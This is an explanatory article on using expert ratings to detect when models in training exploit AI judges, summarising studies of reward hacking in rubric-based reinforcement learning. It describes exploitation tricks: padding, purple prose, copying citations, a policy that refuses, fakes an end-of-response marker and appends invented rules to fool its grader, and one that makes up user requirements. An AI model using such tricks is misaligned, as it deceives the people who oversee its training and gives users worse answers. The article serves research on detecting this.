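# Expert ratings as a reference standard for detecting exploitation of AI judges

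## Why AI judges are checked against human experts

An expert check on an AI judge compares the scores that one AI model gave while training or testing another with the scores that human specialists give the same work. Developers need this check because AI models now do much of the grading in AI development. A program can grade a mathematics problem or a piece of code by comparing the answer with a known result or running tests. A short story, a literature review or a reply to a patient has no answer key, and human readers are too slow and too expensive to score the thousands of drafts that a training run produces. A language model can score them cheaply, but the model in training may drift towards whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be good work.

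The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares the policy's outputs, either by overall impression or against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. The judge's score can serve as the reward during training or as the result of a test afterwards.

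### How a judge's score becomes a reward

Many current systems are trained with group relative policy optimization. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training step makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An output with score r receives a weight of (r − the group's mean) ÷ the group's standard deviation. The training step has no information about which output was better except these scores, so it reinforces anything that raises them.

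In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on prompts for short stories of up to 4,000 words. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave each story up to 100 points across six merits, including narrative arc and depth of character, and deducted points for ten kinds of fault, such as cliché and over-explanation. It could also give a bonus and a penalty, each of up to 8 points, for anything the rubric left out. The reward was the total after scaling and some corrections for length and repetition. Judging cost about $60 for the whole run, compared with roughly $400 for computing.

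Literature reviews need a different rubric for every question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and then write a long answer with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria for each question after a search for relevant documents, and added new ones during training. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The rubric score was the weighted sum of those marks divided by the sum of the positive weights, with negative weights for criteria that described faults.

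A good answer to a clinical question has to be factual, complete, safe and suitably uncertain, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) says exact answer matching cannot assess these qualities. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote for each prompt. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how each criterion carries positive or negative points and is marked as met or unmet. A rubric for a parent's question about a feverish child might award points for naming the signs that call for emergency care and deduct points for recommending aspirin. Physicians cannot write such lists for every training question, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses language models to draft them from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items per question, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

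### Judge error and judge exploitation

All judges make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one found in medical tasks, called "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives a high mark on a criterion although the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) counted such mistakes before any rubric training. They compared GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, with the majority vote of three stronger AI models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when the panel did not in 10.3% of judgments, and withheld credit that the panel gave in another 6.8%.

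Ordinary judge error exists before training starts, and where it affects good and bad answers alike, it mostly adds noise. *Judge exploitation* is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors or biases rather than from better work. It grows because training optimizes the policy against the judge. An answer that happens to trigger such an error scores above its group's average, and the training step then makes similar answers more common. This requires no intent to deceive. The judge may not change at all during this process, while the policy produces more answers that the judge gets wrong.

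Mahmoud and colleagues measured this every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. The stronger judge still made errors, but the policy did not rely on them more as training continued.

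Training produced more errors but few new kinds. Across 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the most common error was crediting an answer that supplied only one of the two things a criterion demanded. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The panel is itself made of AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a stronger reference rather than as the truth, but the HealthBench result is consistent with its findings.

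Exploitation can look quite mundane in the text. Rajendhran and colleagues observed that models optimized towards the merits in their rubric wrote purple prose, so they added "overwrought language" to the list of faults. They also found that very short stories could score too well because they contain fewer sentences to fault. Shao and colleagues give the example of a policy that copies retrieved passages word for word to raise its citation score, and report that higher training reward did not always bring better results on later tests. The instructions for rubric-writing models in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warn against templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length and superficial coverage.

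Developers can only penalize a trick that somebody has noticed, and noticing the purple prose required comparing the model's stories with human ones. A penalty also does not always eliminate the trick. Two human annotators, who did not know which model had written each output, preferred the finished story model to its untrained starting point in 67.5% of comparisons, but they still found some of its language heavy and over-insistent. The same output can contain both real gains and leftover exploitation, and the judge's score does not separate them.

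### From human labellers to gold models

The problem is older than rubrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Human labellers chose the better of two summaries of a post. The researchers then trained an early form of model judge, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, and they trained the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to raise that number.

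The team tested how far they could optimize a policy against the reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained a series of policies, each with a different penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. The labellers' approval rose under light optimization, but as optimization increased, it fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One of the most heavily optimized policies summarized a post about taking up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and most of the sample summaries from that policy ended with a plea such as "pls halp".

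Anyone who reads carefully can see that these summaries of Reddit posts are bad, even without special knowledge. The labellers were contractors whom the researchers had trained, and on one set of comparisons they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In fields like medicine and research, AI judges are checked against experts because an untrained reader will often miss a wrong drug dose or a misreported experiment in fluent, well-organized text.

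Human ratings were already a bottleneck in 2020, when the training data for the summaries took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than they could afford to measure the rise and fall precisely. They replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its output as the truth. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its ratings and acted as the judges in training. A *gold rating* is the reference rating against which researchers check the judge. The 6-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings in this experiment, whereas human experts supply them in an expert check.

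The gold score rose and then fell while the training judge's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with simple formulas. In these, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. When the policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, the formula is

R = d(α − βd)

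and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger judges had smaller values of β, so quality held up for longer. Larger policies started out better, but the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the judge, and an expert check relies on the same interpretation.

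They also worked out what would happen if random noise were the judge's only fault. Suppose that the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow a normal distribution. Selecting outputs for a high score then raises true quality by only a fraction of the apparent gain:

Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. The judge overstates the progress, but true quality never falls. A fall in the gold score therefore suggests a more systematic error, unless the noise breaks these assumptions. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, a judge trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep favouring length long after it stops helping.

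The pattern still appears with newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Most of these policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from a stronger gold judge fell. Other policies in the study learned to fool the gold judge too.

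### What an expert check takes for granted

Expert ratings are useful as a reference only if they are *held-out*, meaning nobody has used them to train the policy, to train or tune the judge, or to choose between versions of either. It is easy to break this condition by accident. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected up to that point. This is a sensible way to improve a reward model, but a label used to train the judge is no longer independent evidence about it. Choosing between versions causes a less obvious problem. If a team trains ten policies and releases the one that experts rated highest, some of its lead is luck because the ratings are noisy, and the team needs fresh ratings to find out how much.

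Even with held-out ratings, the check depends on two assumptions about the experts. One is that they can detect the quality they are rating. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment, where the gold score was correct by definition. They note that real people may choose an output that only appears to be what they want, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An expert who rates a literature review without opening the papers it cites could be misled in much the same way.

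The other assumption is that experts do not share the judge's weaknesses. Comparing their ratings can only reveal a bias that is stronger in the judge than in the experts. For example, the reward model for Reddit summaries was biased towards longer text. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while human raters preferred it about three quarters of the time. If the raters had favoured longer text just as strongly, the two sets of ratings would have agreed and the reward model would have looked sound. Both assumptions can be tested by experiment, and the evidence on each follows.

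## How an expert check is run and what it measures

In an expert check, the AI judge and human experts rate the same outputs, and researchers compare how much improvement each reports. Most steps of the procedure are meant to keep factors other than quality from affecting the ratings. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) followed many of these steps in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model judged each plan against ten rubric items. After training, 25 machine learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the untrained model's.

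### Choosing tasks and outputs

The check requires tasks that were not used in training. The policy has had many chances to learn what satisfies the judge on a training task, so its output there is a poor guide to how it handles new tasks. Goel and colleagues extracted 6,872 research goals from conference papers for training and kept a separate set of 685 for testing. The experts saw 100 of the test goals.

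*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a model trained to write research reports. The test questions, criteria and reference materials were kept out of the training data and the reward, and the AI judges that scored the tests were different models from the training judge. A gain that depends on the training judge's scoring tendencies should therefore shrink or disappear on the tests.

Human labels can become unreliable as a test once they have been used to tune a judge or train a policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tuning a judge on a subset of 15 directories until it exactly matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same judge matched them 51.9% of the time. Early tests in that project also gave AI agents access to workspaces containing the results of previous evaluations, which the paper likens to reading the answer key. If a policy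 can open files or search the web, test materials must be kept where it cannot access them, even if they were never used in training or tuning.

The researchers should next collect outputs on these tasks from the untrained policy, from several points during training and from the final version, using the same settings each time. If the policy writes several outputs per task, they should pick one at random, because ratings of the best-looking output would reflect the selection as well as the policy.

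Without outputs from the untrained policy, the researchers would have to compare absolute scores, and AI judges often use a scale differently from people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three raters and an AI judge scored 150 responses for harmfulness. The judge ranked the responses much as the raters did, but it appeared to rate some groups of them as less harmful on average. The study therefore uses the judge's scores to measure changes over training, not absolute levels. If a judge is always half a point too generous, the error cancels out when one of its scores is subtracted from another.

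Grading outputs from the middle of training shows when the judge's score stopped tracking quality. Goel and colleagues monitored their training run with a stronger AI grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used to compute the reward. The training judge's scores rose throughout, but after about step 120 the stronger grader's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was inflating the training judge's scores. They chose the version from step 100 for their main results. Because they used an AI grader to guide that choice, the expert ratings remained held out.

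### Blinding, matching and asking

Raters should not know which model wrote an output, when in training it was written or what score the judge gave it. A rater who knows that a plan comes from the newer model may expect it to be better, and one who has seen the judge's score may give a score closer to it. The raters in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* had none of this information.

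Raters can sometimes tell which model wrote an answer even when the labels are removed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their medical policies wrote answers 2.8 to 4.1 times as long after training, and a rater who sees dozens of such pairs could learn to recognize the trained model. Goel and colleagues penalized plans longer than 750 words during training to stop the policy from gaining reward through length, and this also removes an obvious clue to the source.

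A rater may favour whichever output comes first. With AI judges, researchers can control for this by having them compare each pair in both orders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which tests rubric training in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, did this with two AI judges and counted a verdict as a win or loss only if it was the same in both orders. A human expert would remember the first reading, so researchers usually have to randomize the order across pairs and raters instead.

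Raters also need to know the subject. Goel and colleagues gave each research goal to three experts on its topic and allowed 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. The three annotators in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* were ordinary users, and the paper treats their verdicts only as a sanity check. Ordinary users can tell whether a reply is pleasant to read and follows the request, but they are less likely to notice that an experiment lacks a necessary control.

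Experts can compare two outputs overall, compare them on particular qualities, or mark each one against the judge's rubric, and the results can differ considerably. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70.0% of comparisons. They thought its plans addressed the requirements better in 77.1% and were sounder in 72.5%, but clearer to execute in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%. During training, the judge's marks for efficient use of money and effort had risen, while the stronger AI grader's marks for the same quality had fallen. The experts' feasibility ratings support the stronger grader, so the efficiency gain reported by the judge was probably an error that training had reinforced. That error would not have been visible from the overall win rate alone.

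Marking against the rubric shows whether the judge applied the criteria correctly, but not whether they were the right criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong AI models compare a medical policy trained with their better judge against the same policy before that training. When the models used the rubric, they chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they chose the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something in the answer, so padding and false statements lowered the score little. Experts who only filled in this rubric could have confirmed the gain without saying which answer they would rather give a patient.

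### The judge–expert gap

The *judge–expert gap* is the improvement that the judge reports minus the improvement that the experts report on the same outputs:

gap = (J₁ − J₀) − (E₁ − E₀).

J₀ and J₁ are the judge's average scores before and after training, and E₀ and E₁ are the experts' averages.

With pairwise comparisons, the scores are win rates. Suppose that the judge prefers the trained model to the untrained one in 80% of pairs and experts prefer it in 55%. A model compared with itself would win half the time, so both sides start from 50%. The judge reports a gain of 30 points and the experts report a gain of 5:

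(80 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 25 points.

The experts confirm five points of the reported 30-point gain. Some of the other 25 may still be real, because experts can miss an improvement and random rating errors pull their win rate towards 50%. The five confirmed points are reliable only to the extent that the experts don't share the judge's biases.

The calculation only works if the judge's and experts' results are on the same scale. Goel and colleagues' experts also scored each plan from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 7.31 to 7.89, about 6% of the scale. Yet the same experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons. Subtracting a rise in rubric points from a win rate would therefore be meaningless. The simplest solution is to convert the judge's scores into preferences by counting the higher-scored output on each task as the winner.

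Ties need a rule as well. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the majority of the AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of pairs, declared a tie in 23.3% and preferred the untrained model in 13.3%. The majority of the human annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the untrained one in 8.7%, which leaves about 41% without a winner. The gap depends on what happens to the pairs without a winner:

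| Treatment of pairs without a winner | AI judges | Human annotators | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as no win for the trained model | 63.3% | 50.7% | 12.6 |
| Count as half a win | 75.0% | 71.0% | 4.0 |
| Leave out | 82.6% | 85.4% | −2.8 |

The first rule is misleading because a model compared with itself would no longer score 50%, and a group that declares more ties would seem to report less progress. Counting a tie as half a win keeps the starting point at 50% and still reflects how often raters saw no difference. Leaving ties out also keeps the starting point, but it measures only pairs where raters had a preference. Under either of the two sound rules, the results give little evidence of exploitation, although the sample was small and the raters were not experts. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, since the choice can change the sign of the gap.

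The gap is a difference between averages, so it can be small even when the AI judge and the experts often disagree about individual outputs. Disagreements that go equally in both directions cancel out, but a gap appears when the judge's disagreements mostly favour the trained model. In Goel and colleagues' study, a jury of three AI models agreed only modestly with the experts (Cohen's kappa was 0.297, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), yet both the jury and the experts found that training had improved the plans.

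A gap between a policy's training score and its score on an expert measure can come from the judge or from the rubric the judge applies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a medical policy whose score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI model applied both sets of criteria, so the contrast comes from the criteria. Told only "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. A developer who saw only the gap might have replaced the judge, but the paper traces part of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency with many small pieces of advice. Grouping the same criteria,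 so that the policy earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. Having experts mark responses on the same rubric and also compare them overall would help to distinguish judge errors from rubric problems.

### Why agreement before training is not enough

Developers usually test a judge against human ratings before they use it. This test measures agreement only on the outputs that existed at the time. Training then changes the outputs, so a second check may be needed even if the first result was good.

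Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 90% of ordinary outputs and on none of the outputs that contain a certain trick. If one output in a thousand contains the trick before training, overall agreement is 89.9%, and a sample of 200 outputs has less than a one in five chance of including one that does. If training raises the share to 40%, agreement falls to 54%, even though the judge has not changed and the original measurement was correct.

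In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied the exploitation of AI judges using mathematics problems, where a program could determine the true result. The judges compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and some marked strings such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy resembled any of the 14 tricks in the study, so the researchers first taught the policy to produce them occasionally, then trained it against different judges.

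Across the four main judges, accuracy before training predicted exploitation worse than chance. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and a related judge was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the other judge in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

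A better predictor was the number of times per training step that a trick would earn a reward:

responses per step × share of responses with the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the trick for which this number was highest at the start. A trick that always fools the judge is harmless as long as the policy never produces it, and a modest flaw can matter if the policy encounters it often. Ordinary agreement figures don't measure how well a trick fools the judge or how often the policy produces it.

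Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with judges that score general writing and advice. They trained several judges to imitate a gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Two of these judges had almost the same agreement, about 0.86. Policies trained with one of them received very high scores from the gold judge, though those scores turned out to be deceptive. Policies trained with the other did well only with their own judge. The difference was that the first judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

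### AI judges used as gold

Having experts rate every checkpoint would take far too long, so researchers often use ratings from a stronger AI judge, or a panel of such judges, as the gold ratings. The procedure and formula stay the same.

The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers call the share of newly credited criteria that this panel rejects the *exploitation rate*:

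exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits.

A rate of zero means that each new credit was accepted by at least one panel model. The rate leaves out older credits so that the untrained policy's mistakes don't hide what the policy is currently learning. The measure is cautious because it counts a credit only if all three models reject it.

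The rate climbed with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but not with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it stayed between 19% and 28% with the stronger judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

Because the panel is only a stronger reference, not ground truth, the researchers tested it against medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the experts' marks support ranking it below the panel. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so these figures give little reason to assume the panel is right when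 the two disagree. The answers in this test also came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge, so the test has the same weakness as any agreement figure measured before training.

Strong AI judges can also disagree about whether training made a model's answers better or worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare trained and untrained policies without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. A team would therefore have reported either a great success or a serious failure in science, depending on which model it used as the reference standard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had matched physicians' marks on medical criteria almost as well as the average physician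 did, scoring 0.62 against 0.65, but that result could not show which model was right about science.

A policy can also learn to deceive a gold judge that it never trains against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues describe a small policy, Llama-3.1-8B, whose score from the gold judge improved slowly for several hundred steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found the same trick throughout. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the policy refused and claimed that a platform rule forbade it. It then printed a false end-of-response marker, followed by text that praised the refusal as correct and cited an invented rule banning exactly this kind of essay. The gold judge treated the added text as evidence that the refusal was right.

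The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public test with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Another policy, trained with pairwise comparisons, made up requirements that its own answer met and added them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. A developer relying on either AI judge would have found almost no gap.

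These studies have to infer exploitation from disagreement between judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting a bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary AI judge and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the output contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or praise for itself:

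biased score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

The policy trains on the biased score while the researchers record both scores. The average difference between the two is half the share of outputs that contain the feature, so a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of outputs contain it. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to when this difference had grown and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs.

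Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to exploitation. It began as early as step 68 for a bias towards kind closing phrases in medical answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in general instructions. Features that often accompanied good answers at the start tended to be exploited sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. One self-praising policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Because the onset varied so widely, a single check during training could easily come too early.

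The clean judge is still a language model with its own biases. These affect both scores equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference shows the planted bias clearly but not any unplanned ones. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the clean score as a working reference for quality. Their environment is useful for testing whether a detection method works, but developers cannot use it to identify the biases an ordinary judge already has.

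Human experts are less likely to share those biases with the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues say they cannot rule out errors common to their panel and the training judges, and there is some evidence that language models make similar errors. In their study, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost identical. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge recorded a smaller loss of quality than an unrelated judge did. Experts can also check a claim against a source or against what happens in practice, and a human reader can see that an essay is missing even when the response contains a false end marker.

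A stronger AI judge can check a weaker one only if a stronger one exists, so Goel and colleagues note that developers of frontier models would need human experts. Their study used AI graders throughout development and human experts only once, at the end, and only for machine learning. They also trained separate models for medicine and for other sciences, but the evidence that those models improved comes only from AI judges.

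## Where experts and AI judges part on writing, research and advice

Researchers have compared experts with AI judges on fiction, academic papers, literature reviews and clinical answers. In most of these comparisons, experts and judges read the same texts, and no model had been trained against the judge beforehand. Disagreement in this setting shows a weakness that a model could exploit. Exploitation happens only when a model in training produces outputs that take advantage of the weakness and training reinforces them.

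How much a policy can exploit an AI judge depends on how the judge's ratings differ from those of experts. Random errors mostly add noise, but if the judge overrates something the policy can easily produce, such as a long list of points covered, training can push the policy to produce more of it. If the judge underrates a quality that experts value, training doesn't encourage the policy to acquire that quality, and the policy may lose it even if it never finds a way to exploit the judge.

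### Fiction and literary prose

Experts and ordinary readers can disagree sharply about fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models, all now several generations old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared unlabeled pairs of one human and one AI excerpt, and chose which was closer to the target author's style and which was better written. The writers also served as the expert readers, but none rated their own excerpts.

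The study collected 10,920 judgments and summarized them as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a ratio below 1 means readers favoured the human text, and a ratio above 1 means they favoured the AI text.

| AI text and question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted model, quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
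| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |

When the models worked from ordinary prompts, which included some instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the trained writers' text, but general readers thought the AI text was better written. A developer who used general readers as the reference would have concluded that the models already wrote better than trained writers.

For 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time. Experts now preferred the AI text on both questions, choosing it in 74% of comparisons for style and 58% for quality. A ratio of 8.16 therefore does not mean that they chose it eight times as often. General readers chose it in 80% of comparisons for style and 70% for quality.

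This training used books and no judge, so the reversal isn't a case of exploitation. It seems to have happened because fine-tuning removed habits that experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with high detection scores, and clichés and similar stylistic features explained about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to what the detector picked up. Old expert ratings can't be carried over to a new version of the policy, because experts who rejected a model's fiction before a change in training may prefer it afterwards.

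The two groups also gave different reasons. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) describe an experiment of the same design in which 28 expert and 131 lay judges explained each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. The researchers later told writers which of the excerpts they preferred came from AI, and interviewed 21 of them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI prose from human prose.

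Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split without asking readers for their reasons. They took 1,471 stories that 101 people had rated in five earlier studies, measured 17 features of each and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers formed two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary, while the second, mostly experts, gave more to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. A policy can probably adjust its sentence length and vocabulary more easily than it can develop a theme, so a judge that weighted features as the lay readers did would be easier to exploit.

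Unlike these studies, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) measured AI judges against experts. It combined five existing datasets, four with expert verdicts and one with crowd votes, into a test of 4,729 comparisons. Choosing at random would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0%, OpenAI's o1 51.7%, and o3, the best general-purpose model, 64.3%. Skywork, a specialized reward model, scored 60.5%, although it reaches 93% on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. The researchers also trained their own reward model on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them, and it scored 74.3%.

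Part of this test measures whether a judge can tell human text from AI text. In one dataset of human and AI passages, GPT-4o chose the preferred text in only 7.5% of pairs. The Pangram detector, which wasn't built to assess quality, chose it in every pair and scored 65.0% overall, higher than any general-purpose model. A judge could therefore do well on much of the test and still be poor at comparing two AI drafts, which is what it has to do during training. But GPT-4o also scored below chance, at 37.8%, on a dataset of AI paragraphs and their edited versions, so its errors weren't limited to comparing human text with AI text.

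### Sections of academic papers

Recent models still tend to rate AI prose above published human prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a 2026 paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from high-quality published papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol wrote replacements of similar length, and the same two models judged each replacement against the original, with the pair presented in both orders. The AI version won 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges scored both versions against an AI-generated rubric, the AI version won every time.

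This experiment uses text written by experts as its reference instead of expert ratings. Nobody who knew the subject compared the two versions. Li and colleagues assume that a section from a good paper is better than a model's replacement. This is plausible on average but could be wrong for a particular paper, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the AI version.

That explanation fits a win rate of 63.5% better than one of 100%. The researchers traced the rubric's result to its generated criteria, which listed the specific claims, methods and findings that a section should mention. Replacements that summarized the whole paper scored well, while the originals lost points for details that their authors had deliberately left out. Experts might well consider those omissions a merit, but training against the rubric would encourage a policy to include everything in every section.

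Li and colleagues then used the human originals to fix the rubrics. An AI model repeatedly revised the instructions for generating the rubrics, and the researchers kept the version under which the originals outscored the replacements by the most. On papers the revising model had not seen, the replacements scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals before the revisions and 2.8 points lower afterwards.

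A method that rewards any lead for human text could produce a rubric that only detects human authorship. To test this, the researchers sorted human papers by quality and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. The new rubrics scored the best human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, the middle group 0.95 above and the weakest 0.37 above. A rubric that detected only authorship would not obviously produce this pattern, so the new rubrics seem to capture at least some of what makes a paper good.

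### Literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 experts who had experience writing AI papers to compare human and AI literature reviews on topics from their own fields. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts in random order and could look up the cited papers. They compared the drafts on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness as a starting point. They could also declare a tie or reject both drafts as unacceptable. Their guidelines included warnings against mistaking fluent prose for quality or a large number of citations for good coverage.

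In about 3,000 judgments, human drafts came first on all five questions. The experts chose the AI draft as more useful overall in 208 (23.0%) of the 904 human-AI comparisons where they named a winner.

Zhao and colleagues then had Qwen3-235B, an open model, judge 500 of the comparisons with a short prompt. They converted both sets of verdicts into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. For overall usefulness, human drafts scored 1,669 with the experts, and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, scored 1,449. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, GPT-5.2 scored 2,490 and human drafts scored 310, which put them eighth out of ten.

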